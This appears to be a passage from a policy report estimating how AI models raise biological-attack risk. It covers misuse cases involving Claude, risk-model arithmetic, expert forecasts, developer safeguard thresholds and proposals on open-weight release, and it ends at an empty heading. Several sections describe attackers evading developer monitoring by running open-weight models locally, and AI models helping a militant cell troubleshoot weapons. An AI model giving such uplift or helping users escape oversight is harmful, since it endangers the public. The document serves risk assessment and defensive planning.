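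If a lack of hands-on skill and organisation held earlier programmes back, their failures are reassuring only as long as AI cannot supply either. The Belfer Center notes that language models and open biological tools can help people reason through laboratory instructions and work out why something failed. A novice would otherwise ask an experienced colleague for this kind of help.

In one of Anthropic's cases about conventional weapons, a cell in northern Yemen used Claude in place of human software engineers on several guided-weapon projects. It ran several copies of the model at once and gave them different jobs. When a test firing apparently failed, the group returned within hours to ask Claude why. It still had no working weapon that Anthropic knew of, but it could investigate the failure without recruiting a specialist.

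That example probably overstates what AI could do for a biological programme. The Yemeni group already had the hardware and relevant expertise but needed software, which current models write very well. A model cannot do laboratory work for someone the way it can write software. In the largest laboratory trial, mid-2025 models made little measurable difference to beginners.

A former Boko Haram fighter told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy", according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). But The Decoder reports that when one faction used AI to work out how fighters in a film jumped trenches on motorcycles, eighteen men died in training and eight made the jump. Good instructions may reduce the number of attempts a group needs, but people still have to practise.

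AI could also ease Shapiro's dilemma. A group that consults a chatbot needs fewer specialists and fewer messages between members, so fewer people might inform on it and the authorities have less to intercept. Broekaert and Clarke expect chatbots to do some of the work of the planners who used to coach attackers online.

The groups that gain most from AI may therefore be those like Aum Shinrikyo, with trained members, money and a wish to cause mass casualties but little relevant experience. Researchers studying uplift have given such groups the least attention.

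### What developers cannot see

All five biological cases are known because the scientists used Claude and Anthropic reviewed their use of it. Anthropic could not see everything even on its own service, because the platform for virologists kept no record of its users' questions. It could not see requests at all once they went to another company's model. Gounder quotes Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who commended Anthropic but stressed that its efforts were voluntary. He added that no US policy requires companies to assess frontier models for biological risks.

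People who run an open-weight model on their own hardware leave no logs with any developer. By April 2026, Broekaert and Clarke had found Islamic State supporters recommending locally run models because, as one wrote, a company "may report you to the feds".

State-linked users can also work without Claude. A Chinese defence researcher who built targeting software with Claude also ran a separate model on an internal network. The Yemeni cell had built simulation tools that worked offline without Claude, so Anthropic could not end its work by banning its accounts.

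The loss matters for intelligence as well as for prevention. Anthropic argues that AI companies now have information that governments lack, because researchers reveal their projects and priorities when they ask for help. As downloadable models improve, fewer researchers will need to ask a company. Reported cases could then fall while misuse rises, and assessors could mistake the decline for good news.

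If someone runs a model locally, investigators who seize the computer may find the model and its saved conversations, much as the Austrian police found chat logs. But investigators need a reason to suspect the owner first, whereas a developer that hosts a model can notice misuse by someone not yet under suspicion. This helps only if the developer acts on what it sees. Broekaert and Clarke say that OpenAI had flagged the chats of the person who carried out a 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, and failed to respond properly.

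### What a quiet year can show

No publicly known biological attack has involved AI, but this is only weak evidence that AI has not raised the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that one serious biological attack would occur every ten years on average without AI, and that an assessor considers it equally likely that AI has doubled that rate or left it unchanged. If attacks occur independently, the chance of a year without an attack is e^(−0.1), or about 90%, at the old rate and e^(−0.2), or about 82%, at the doubled rate. One such year should therefore lower the assessor's confidence in a doubling from 50% to 47.5%. It would take about 29 such years in a row to lower it to 5%.

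A much larger increase would be detectable sooner. If AI had raised the rate tenfold, to one attack a year, the chance of a year without attacks would be only 37%, and one such year would lower the assessor's confidence in that increase from 50% to 29%. The lack of attacks so far is therefore better evidence against a sudden surge than against a moderate rise.

Even this calculation assumes that any effect would appear at once. Open-weight models roughly as capable as those in the largest laboratory trial have been available for less than a year, and a biological plot could take far longer to prepare. Failed attempts would be more frequent than attacks, and so more informative, but they are easier to miss. Broekaert and Clarke note that the authorities never publicly discuss many of the plots they foil, and they may never learn of an attempt that fails in somebody's home.

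## Risk models and expert forecasts

Risk models estimate how much risk an AI model adds when many people each have a small chance of carrying out a successful attack, which trials and case records don't show. Analysts add up the chances across everyone who might try, and they ask experts to estimate the quantities that nobody has measured.

### Adding up many small chances

An analyst first sorts potential attackers into classes, such as specialists and everyone else. Each class has a number of people n, an average number of attempts per person per year r, and a chance s that an attempt succeeds. Multiplying the three gives the number of successful attacks to expect from that class in a year, and adding the classes together gives the total:

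λ = n₁r₁s₁ + n₂r₂s₂ + …

If attacks happen independently at an average rate of λ per year, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−λ), which is close to λ when λ is small.

An invented case has 10,000 specialists and 1,000,000 other people. In each group, one person in a million attempts an attack in a given year. Specialists succeed in 10% of attempts and the others in 0.1%. The specialists contribute 10,000 × 0.000001 × 0.1 = 0.001 attacks a year, and the others contribute 1,000,000 × 0.000001 × 0.001 = 0.001. The total is 0.002, so the yearly chance of an attack is about 0.2%.

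If a widely available model raises the non-specialists' success rate to 1%, they contribute an average of 0.01 attacks a year, and the yearly chance of an attack rises to about 1.1%. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one attack rises from about 6% to 28%.

Intent matters as much as ability. If the non-specialists made attempts a tenth as often, the yearly chance would be about 0.11% before the model arrived and 0.2% afterwards. The lower attempt rate would cancel the whole effect of the higher success rate. An assessor who knows exactly what a model can do but misjudges intent by a factor of ten can misjudge the risk by nearly as much.

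The spread of a model affects s because s is an average over people who have its help and people who don't. Suppose the capable model is a closed service whose safeguards let only 5% of the non-specialists get useful help. Their average success rate is then 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 0.1%, or 0.145%, and the yearly chance of an attack is about 0.24%. An equally capable open-weight model would raise that chance to 1.1%. The calculation probably understates the risk from the closed service, because people who mean to attack will try harder than others to get past the safeguards.

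### The likeliest source of an attack

*Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) breaks the success rate down into a chain of steps, all of which an actor must complete. The model has a few very powerful actors and a great many weak ones. An actor's chance of completing each step rises with its power along an S-shaped curve, similar to the one CAISI uses for test tasks.

They found that any harmful release would probably come from a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. But as the number of steps needed for a release falls, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source.

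As a hypothetical example, suppose 10 strong actors each have a 90% chance of success at each step, a million weak actors each have a 10% chance, and every actor tries once.

| Steps in the chain | Expected successes, strong actors | Expected successes, weak actors |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4.8 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 5.3 | 1 |
| 5 | 5.9 | 10 |
| 4 | 6.6 | 100 |

Cutting the number of steps from seven to five raises the strong actors' successes by less than a quarter but multiplies the weak actors' successes by a hundred. An AI model that carries out a step for its user shortens the chain in this way, which is a reason to watch for agents that do the work as well as chatbots that explain it.

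When the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits success the most. An actor with chances of 90%, 90% and 1% at three steps has a 0.81% chance of completing all of them. A model that made both of the easier steps certain would raise that only to 1%, but one that doubled the chance at the hardest step would raise it to 1.6%. A large gain on a test may therefore mean little if the test covers a step that was never the main obstacle. For defense, Sandberg and Nelson conclude that the steps should stay difficult and hard to bypass.

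### An estimate for lone attackers

GovAI's report, by Luca Righetti, applies this kind of arithmetic to one scenario, a deliberate release by at most five people that causes an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. It leaves out states, larger groups such as Aum Shinrikyo, and agents that do not spread from person to person, so the total risk from biological misuse should be higher than its estimate.

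The estimate multiplies six quantities: the number of people who have a given education and enough money, the share of them who could do the technical work, the share of those who could also carry out the rest of a plan without being stopped, the yearly rate at which such people would try, the chance that a release would start an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it did. GovAI used population figures of about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with bachelor's degrees in science or engineering, and 200 million others.

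Most of these inputs are uncertain, so GovAI gave each one a range and ran a Monte Carlo simulation. The simulation picked a random value from each range, multiplied the values together and repeated this 100,000 times. The spread of the answers shows how uncertain the inputs make the result. The table gives the central estimates with their 90% ranges.

| | Baseline | With the AI capabilities |
|---|---|---|
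| People able to carry out an attack | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.9 million) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (about 1,200 to 305,000) |

The right-hand column is for a hypothetical model that would raise the share of science graduates who succeed at the laboratory work by ten percentage points and help them write plans that a panel of security experts rated satisfactory. No published trial has established an effect of that size in the laboratory. GovAI's figures also don't account for any new safeguards, so they apply better to an open-weight model than to one where a company controls access.

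The number of capable people rises elevenfold, but the risk rises only sevenfold, because the newly capable people are less likely to attempt an attack. GovAI assumes that biologists with doctorates would attempt one at a rate of 0.3 per million people a year, ten times the baseline rate for people with bachelor's degrees. Multiplying the central values attributes roughly 70% of the baseline risk to the 150,000 people with doctorates. With the AI capabilities, their share falls to about 20%, and people with bachelor's degrees account for most of the rest. Sandberg and Nelson described the same reversal, although here it comes from making a step easier instead of removing one.

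The figures for expected deaths are medians of the simulated results. When a few simulated outcomes are enormous, the average is well above the median. Ranges this wide imply an average about four times the median if the results follow a log-normal curve, on which an estimate is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. A government that weighs expected harm against the cost of a safeguard should use the average, which makes the safeguard look more worthwhile.

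GovAI values the additional 12,000 deaths a year at about $100 billion, enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. It recommends targeted safeguards and warns against overreaction, since natural pandemics and other public health problems also need money. In another scenario, AI or other technology also helps identify more dangerous viruses, and expected deaths rise to 52,000 a year. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only to 1.3%, so most of the increase comes from deadlier epidemics.

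### How little anyone knows about intent

The attempt rate is the weakest input. GovAI estimated about 0.01 attempts per million science graduates a year from known cases of people pursuing chemical, biological or similar weapons, and 0.1 from a comparison with publicly listed attempts to assassinate US presidents. Individual survey answers about people with bachelor's degrees went as high as 100 per million, which GovAI thought unreasonable and possibly the result of misreading the question.

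Public records may also miss most attempts. The United States has had about eight publicly known incidents involving the poison ricin this century, or 0.3 a year. Some specialists told GovAI they were convinced that more than ten people a year had such intentions, over thirty times the rate of publicly known incidents. Government agencies with access to unpublished cases could narrow this range.

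Many would-be attackers also give up. GovAI estimated that of those who put in a month of effort, about a third would last three months and only 8% a year. It based this on attack plots and survey answers, with studies of diets and gym memberships as a sanity check. A model that helped only the most persistent would therefore barely raise the overall success rate. To raise it much, the model would have to help people who quit after a few months, either by getting them to a result sooner or by keeping them motivated.

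That second effect links ability to intent. Someone who expects a year of work and a 1% chance of success is less likely to start than someone who expects three months and 20%. GovAI therefore doubled the attempt rate of the two less trained classes in its AI scenario. Without the doubling, risk rises only four- to fivefold under its central values. Changing several inputs at once can have a much larger effect than their separate effects suggest. Expected deaths from attempts by people with bachelor's degrees stayed below 10,000 a year when only the laboratory success rate rose to 10%, and below 33,000 when only the attempt rate rose to one per million. Raising both brought expected deaths above 100,000.

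There is no direct evidence that better AI makes people more willing to attempt biological attacks, and the terrorists who have used AI so far have mostly pursued conventional methods. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) judges the effect of AI on attempts, success and severity separately instead of giving a single number, using the British government's scale of phrases for probability. It assigns more confidence to AI raising success rates than to AI raising the number of attempts, which seems right. Separate judgements also let a reader reject one without discarding the others.

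### What eleven reviewers thought

Because many of the inputs were one researcher's judgement, GovAI paid six specialists and five superforecasters (generalists with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments) to review them. The median reviewer put the yearly chance of an epidemic at 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) at baseline and 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) with the AI capabilities.

This agreement offers limited reassurance because the reviewers had read a draft with GovAI's reasoning, which could have moved their answers closer to GovAI's. Their individual answers also differed so much that some people's 90% ranges did not overlap. Uncertainty grew at each step of the model, with the reviewers' median range spanning about a factor of ten for the number of people, a hundred for the chance of an epidemic and a thousand for expected deaths. As a warning, GovAI cites earlier work on nuclear terrorism,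 in which the scholars Bunn and Mueller used similar models and reached very different conclusions.

### Whether the steps are independent

Multiplying the chances of success at each step gives the chance of completing them all only if each chance is for people who completed the earlier steps. Suppose half of a group has a 90% chance at each of five steps and the other half has a 10% chance. The group's average chance at each step is 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 0.5⁵, or about 3%. But the first half completes all five steps 59% of the time and the other half almost never does, so the true figure is about 30%. Treating the steps as independent underestimates the risk almost tenfold in this example, because the people who complete one step are mostly those who are likely to complete the next.

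*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) avoids this error by defining each chance as the chance of completing a step for those who have completed all the earlier ones. Multiplying these chances gives the exact overall chance, whether or not the steps are independent. They are hard to measure, however, because a trial that gives every beginner the materials for a late step measures the average beginner's chance of completing it, not the chance for the much smaller number who would have got that far. For this reason, GovAI raised its estimate of practical success from about 20% for less trained people in general to 26% in one table and 33% in another for those who could already do the laboratory work. The difference between the two tables is small compared with the uncertainty in the other inputs.

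Risk models can also overlook partial success. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) acknowledges that its model counts every step as either a success or a failure, so it misses cases in which a step partly succeeds and makes a later one harder. Biological work can partly succeed too, and a published model that simply multiplies stages together would miss those cases.

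Some steps in a risk model have more than one route, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* counts such a step as passed if any route works. If two independent routes each work 10% of the time, the chance of passing is 19%, and blocking one of them only lowers it to 10%. Similarly, a closed model's refusals block only one route when an open-weight model can give the same help.

The formula for λ also assumes that attacks do not influence each other, but terrorism tends to come in waves. GovAI cites a rise in jihadist attacks in Western countries from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen during the 2010s, and heavy news coverage of one attack might inspire others. If attempts cluster, there will be more quiet years and a few much worse ones, even if the long-run average is the same. A government that planned for one event at a time could then face several at once.

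### The parts of the chain that nobody tests

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), Peppin, Reuel and colleagues argued that research on language models had concentrated on an early part of the chain of steps leading to a biological attack. The trials they reviewed tested whether a model helped people find information or write a plan. They knew of no study that measured how better access to information affected the later steps. They called for "whole-chain risk analysis", which would cover materials, skills and facilities as well as the information a model provides. Some of the researchers worked at Cohere and Mistral, which develop AI models.

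They read the evidence as showing that the models of the day posed no immediate risk, but those models are now far out of date. Their criticism of the methods remains more relevant. The largest laboratory trial has since tested practical work, but it supplied the laboratory and materials, and no trial could follow the chain of steps to its end. GovAI's model covers the whole chain and makes its assumptions visible, but it bases the later steps on comparisons and opinion rather than measurement.

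Results from early steps still matter, though this criticism is sometimes used to dismiss them. If a model raises the chance of success at one step from 10% to 50%, and the remaining steps together have a 1% chance, the overall chance rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. That is still small in absolute terms, as Peppin and colleagues would expect, but it is a fivefold increase for everyone who tries. Whether that is alarming depends on how many people try and whether the chance at the later steps really is 1%. The untested steps could be easier or harder than experts assume.

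*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to connect AI test scores to estimates of risk. Experts first estimate the risk without AI. They then judge how a given score, for example on a knowledge test, would change each part of the risk model, and a simulation combines their answers. Analysts can update the estimate when a new AI model is tested, but the link from score to real-world success still rests on expert judgement.

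### The 2025 survey

For its 2025 paper *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that estimate would change if AI had passed certain tests by early 2026.

The median expert gave a baseline of 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of several teams of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. Most participants did not expect AI to reach that level before 2030. The institute and SecureBio ran the test and found that OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025.

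The 1.5% figure is a conditional forecast, so it can't simply be read as the current risk. Someone told to imagine that AI has passed a hard test five years early may also imagine faster progress in general, weaker laws and less time to prepare. The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% would then include the effects of those assumptions as well as the direct effect of better troubleshooting.

Experts in the survey also expected safeguards to reduce the risk. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%, or 0.4% with two safeguards in place. People sometimes attach this result to the wrong scenario. One safeguard was a requirement in major economies that companies selling synthetic DNA and similar material screen their customers and orders. The other was stronger protection against misuse of the AI models, including a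 requirement that frontier models be closed-weight.

The Forecasting Research Institute's list of key findings omits that last condition, which matters a great deal for diffusion. Developers have continued to publish models only months behind the frontier, so the 0.4% figure does not describe the present. Because the figure covers both safeguards together, it also doesn't show how much screening orders would achieve while capable open-weight models remained available. Even a rule like the one the experts imagined could leave a gap if it covered only frontier models, because models behind the frontier soon reach the same capabilities.

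### How forecasters reacted to a real trial

A second survey, reported by Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, tested the forecasters' assumptions by asking 77 people to predict the results of the large laboratory trial with beginners before they were published. Most expected AI to help much more than it did. The virologists were furthest off. Their median prediction was that 40% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, while the superforecasters' was 16% and the actual result was 5.2%. The groups surveyed were small, so the differences between them could be due to chance.

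AI passed a difficult virology test sooner than experts expected, but it helped beginners with lab work less than they expected. The 2025 forecast of 1.5% depended on the link between test performance and practical help to beginners, and the trial suggests that this link is weaker than the experts supposed.

The baseline forecast in the second survey supports the same conclusion. Parry and colleagues asked how likely it was that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. By the time of the survey, o3 had already matched the virologists. If the earlier conditional forecast had been a good guide to later opinion, the median should have been near 1.5%, but it was 0.3%. This evidence is only suggestive, because the respondents were a different group and some may not have known about o3's result.

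Sixty-five of them answered again after learning the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. Their answers also moved closer together. The results may explain some of this, but they had also seen each other's forecasts, and people can converge without better evidence.

Parry and colleagues then asked experts how a different result would change their forecasts. The median forecast of an outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% of beginners succeeded with AI and 5% without it. A fivefold gain in the laboratory thus roughly doubled the forecast risk, as one would expect if the experts think AI affects only some parts of the chain much. They did not expect such a result soon, and their median prediction for the AI group's success rate was 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026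 and 11% in 2030. Given how far experts had underestimated AI's test scores, an assessor should not rely heavily on that slow rise.

| Estimate | Event | Yearly chance at baseline | Yearly chance under the AI condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | Deliberate release by up to five people, over 10,000 deaths | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| GovAI's reviewers | The same | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2025 | Epidemic caused by people, over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5% |
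| Parry and colleagues | Accidental or deliberate outbreak, at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.3%, later 0.2% | 0.7% |

The four rows estimate different things. GovAI counts smaller epidemics, but only those caused deliberately by lone attackers, while Parry and colleagues include laboratory accidents, which an AI system that helps attackers would not necessarily affect. The estimates are also not fully independent, because GovAI's inputs included answers from the 2025 survey. The ratio between the last two columns is probably more useful to an assessor than either column alone. It ranges from about two to seven, and the conditions behind it differ at least as much as the forecasters do.

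### The 2026 panel and the Belfer Center's predictions

In May and June 2026, another survey asked AI experts, superforecasters and the public about all kinds of harm from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert saw a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, or about 4% a year at a constant rate. The most commonly expected causes were errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks, followed by military systems. People deliberately using AI as a weapon ranked lower, alongside transport accidents, and the survey did not separate biological weapons from other kinds.

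The same panel estimated the chance, by 2050, of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert put it at 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Optimists and pessimists agreed that one reason for the difference is that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. Toner's adaptation buffer is part of that time. These figures cover every route to catastrophe through AI, not only biological attacks.

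The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026) examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. Casper, who also co-wrote the critique by Peppin and colleagues, wrote it with Juelich, who interviewed former Boko Haram members, and others. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur. A single attack would be enough to check these predictions, whereas an event with a 0.3% chance each year happens on average once in more than 300 years, too rarely to test the forecast.

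## Planning documents and proposals

Governments and AI companies have to decide what to do while forecasters still disagree. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed. The spread of AI models makes waiting riskier, because researchers need months to test a frontier model and publish the results, and by then people may be able to download a similar model.

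### How governments assess the spread of models

Official assessors have mostly judged what current models add to the threat, and have done less to plan for when anyone can download an equally capable model.

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues, whose advisers include nominees from more than 30 countries, estimated that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of open-weight ones. They also listed measures that would help if safeguards failed. For biological attacks, these include screening DNA orders, detecting outbreaks early, stockpiling medical supplies and strengthening international agreements. They set no dates for these measures and recommended no policy, and they found little evidence of how well any of the measures works against harm from AI.

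The US National Academies concluded in a 2025 report, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, that existing specialised biological models could design individual molecules but not a whole new virus, partly for lack of suitable training data. Researchers have since used a model to generate a heavily modified virus, though it infects bacteria and not people. The National Academies' advice to watch for new datasets remains more useful than their assessment of the tools. A dataset has to exist before anyone can train a model on it, so it gives earlier warning than a test of the finished model.

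The US intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment for 2026 covers the coming year and names AI and quantum computing as critical emerging technologies, as Wang reported in *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment* (2026). A yearly cycle is slow for this subject because, with a lag of four to eight months, a capability that only one company has when the agencies publish one assessment will probably be available to download before the next.

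Under a July 2026 policy on high-risk biological research, the White House science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor advances where AI meets biology, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The policy does not prohibit purely computational research unless it involves a country or other entity of concern, as the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) explains. A Senate bill, S. 4363, would require the next national biodefence threat assessment to cover engineered biology.

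The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarised two years of tests in December 2025. It mainly assesses frontier models, whose performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. The institute has since studied wider availability too, and reported in October 2026 that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models selectively removes the intended abilities, but that the effect may not survive further training. It also tested whether AI coding agents can rebuild a published biological tool from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tool will protect less than its developers expect.

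### Company thresholds

Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, in which they promise stronger safeguards once their models reach specified levels of capability. Bengio and colleagues describe how three companies first applied their frameworks to biology.

| Company | Biological threshold | First models affected |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "High" capability, meaning the model could amplify existing routes to severe harm | ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 Thinking |
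| Anthropic | AI Safety Level 3, which depends partly on knowledge and abilities relevant to weapons | Claude Opus 4 |
| Google DeepMind | An early warning that a model may be nearing a critical level | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think |

OpenAI and Anthropic acted as a precaution, without definitive evidence that their models had reached the threshold. Google DeepMind's early warning gives the company a small adaptation buffer, because it prompts extra safeguards before a model reaches the critical level.

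All three companies were judging their own models. Such a threshold can help a company decide when to add a filter, but it doesn't help a health ministry decide what to buy before other developers catch up. Some companies have begun to address that need separately. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a two-part policy framework for governments, which the Congressional Research Service summarises. One part would require frontier developers to test their models, reduce catastrophic risks and answer to a government agency. The other covers how society could withstand biological and cyber threats that AI makes worse.

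The choice of baseline also affects whether a threshold shifts as models spread. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 measured the help a model gives novices relative to the tools available in 2021. With that fixed baseline, a model cannot fall below the threshold merely because rivals have released similar models. If a company instead compared each new model with whatever people could already download, the threshold would become harder to reach with every release.

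### When a rival releases first

Once a rival has published an equally capable model, a developer's strict safeguards prevent less harm but still cost money. OpenAI and Anthropic both planned for this situation.

OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if it could confirm that another developer had released a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. The change could not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI had to announce it publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood in 2025, similarly allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. In that case, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government for regulation.

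Both clauses rest on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what is already available, which is small when people can already download an equally capable model. The argument is sound for a determined attacker who would switch models, but weaker for people who would ask a chatbot on their phone and never set up an open-weight model. A company that loosens its filters may also detect less misuse if it stops investigating the requests it used to block. Nearly all the known biological cases were found through company monitoring.

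The promise to announce the change may be the most useful part for planners, because a company that used its clause would in effect be telling governments that the adaptation buffer for that capability had ended. But governments should not wait for an announcement, since a company could keep its safeguards for other reasons and never use the clause.

### The case for restricting access

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that governments should keep models capable of catastrophic misuse away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Toner summarises their plan as three forms of control. Governments would track advanced chips to restrict their spread, and developers would guard the weights of dangerous models against theft. Developers would also build safeguards into the models they offer to make them less likely to help with an attack.

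The argument for prevention is stronger in biology than in most fields because deaths in an epidemic can't be undone the way a company can restore hacked computers from a backup. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage over defenders in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. If that is right, even an expensive and imperfect barrier could be worth having.

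However, all three controls become much less effective once a developer publishes the weights. The plan therefore works against would-be biological attackers only if the government of every country able to train a sufficiently capable model also prevents developers from releasing the weights.

Toner accepts that terrorists may try to misuse advanced AI and that a single attack could be catastrophic. But she rejects lasting restriction as the answer, because a given level of AI capability keeps getting cheaper and the controls would become more invasive and less effective.

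She also suspects that the two sides disagree less than they appear to. When she presses advocates of nonproliferation, many turn out to want open releases delayed by a year or two so that defenders can prepare. She reads Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang as an exception because they explicitly want to prevent access indefinitely.

### The case for preparing

Toner would use the adaptation buffer to make society harder to attack. For biology, she suggests screening access to important materials and services, stockpiling protective equipment, expanding disease monitoring, and investing in vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens. She calls the list a sketch, since she is not a biosecurity expert. Limited restrictions could lengthen the buffer by postponing wide availability, and better forecasting could lengthen it by revealing a coming capability sooner.

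*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts measures against harmful uses of AI into three kinds. Avoidance makes harmful use of a model less likely, defence stops that use from causing harm, and remedy limits the damage afterwards. In biology, the threat of prosecution would be avoidance, screening DNA orders would be defence, and treating patients would be remedy. Avoidance becomes harder when people run models on their own computers, where no company sees their requests. But a DNA supplier can check an order, and a hospital can treat a patient, without knowing whether an attacker used a model, or which one.

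Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reach a similar conclusion out of concern for civil liberties. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute sets a high bar for what they call extraordinary government intervention. Three features make an intervention more extraordinary, and each one increases the justification it needs: it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated the harm, it burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, and it bypasses normal democratic procedures.

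They cite earlier attempts to control information as support. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making instructions online. The version that became law covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. The US government also restricted the export of encryption software and investigated a programmer who had released some. It later lifted most of those restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

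Kapoor and Narayanan's main example of successful resilience is cybersecurity, where companies responded to new attacks by finding flaws and distributing fixes. The comparison with biology is limited because a software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, while a vaccine needs trials, factories and people to give the injections. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that attackers were briefly far ahead in the early years of internet worms, and a period like that could do much more harm in biology.

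Their test also does not cleanly separate restriction from resilience. They recommend better screening of DNA orders, yet mandatory screening has two of their three features of restriction: it acts before an AI-assisted attack has occurred, and it burdens companies that sell a legitimate product. It is easier to defend than a ban on open-weight models because it costs less and interferes with far fewer people, and those considerations seem more important.

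### Tiered release and cooperation with China

Several proposals fall between banning open-weight models and allowing all of them. Özcan and colleagues reject the choice between fully open and fully closed models. Bengio and colleagues describe staged release, in which a developer gives access first to outside auditors and then to progressively larger groups. At each stage, testers can find problems while the developer is still able to change its plans.

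Staged release can also give people outside the company more time. If a developer waited a year before publishing weights, a capability that would have spread in four to eight months might take 16 to 20 months to spread. The delay would last only as long as every other developer with an equally capable model also waited.

RAND has also proposed tiers for biological data. Owens (2026) reported on its nine-measure plan in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*. The plan's lead author, Steph Guerra, supports large projects to produce new biological data but would give only legitimate scientists access to the parts most open to misuse. Restricting access could prevent a capability from spreading before anyone has built it, but it would also slow some useful research and would not address data that is already public.

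Any plan to delay open-weight models needs China's cooperation, because Chinese companies publish the most capable ones. By Raschka's figures, if those companies stopped publishing them, the lag between open-weight models and the best closed models would grow from about three months to six. The increase would be larger if American developers stopped too, and it would last until a developer in a third country caught up.

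An epidemic started by a terrorist could reach both the United States and China, so the two governments have a common interest in preventing one. Both also belong to the treaty that bans biological weapons. They could agree to test models for the same dangerous capabilities before anyone publishes the weights, without settling their dispute over distillation or their competition for the lead in AI. Verification would be difficult because neither government could easily check what a developer had learned in private tests. Toner thinks security features built into chips might eventually help to check a US-Chinese agreement on advanced AI, although she doubts they would stop terrorists.

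### Whether the buffer is long enough

Toner concedes the main objection to her strategy, which is that the buffer may be too short or the preparations too hard. A new technique could also suddenly make models people have already downloaded more capable, leaving no buffer at all. If AI advances very quickly, governments might face several new threats at once, and she doubts they would cope.

Her own example shows how quickly a buffer can pass. She judged that one had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, citing OpenAI's February 2025 statement that its models were "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help. The statement was about Deep Research, a product built on a version of o3. By January 2026, open-weight models had roughly matched o3 on general tests, so the buffer lasted about eleven months. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that models of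 that generation helped beginners only modestly, so the warning may have been premature. If it had been right, governments would have had less than a year to prepare.

The time available to defenders is not quite the same as the lag. They lose any months in which the first developer keeps the capability secret or testers have not yet published their results. They gain the months that an attacker needs after downloading the model. If g is the lag, d the delay before defenders learn of the capability, and a the attacker's preparation time, then defenders have

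g − d + a

months from the day they learn of it. A measure that takes T months must therefore start

T − (g − d + a)

months before that day to be ready in time. Suppose the lag is six months, defenders learn of the capability after two, and an attacker needs a year. Defenders then have 16 months, and a measure that takes 29 months has to start 13 months before they know that the capability exists.

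An attacker's preparation time is uncertain, and a trained group with a laboratory might need much less than a year. A cautious planner would therefore count only on the lag, without adding any preparation time.

Measures that arrive late are still worth preparing, though a short buffer is a reason to start earlier. On GovAI's central estimates, the AI capabilities it modelled add about 0.9 percentage points to the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic. If a set of measures could remove that whole addition but arrived two years late, the delay would expose people to about 1.8 percentage points of extra risk in total. That is serious, but the measures would still reduce the risk in every later year.

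### How long screening rules take

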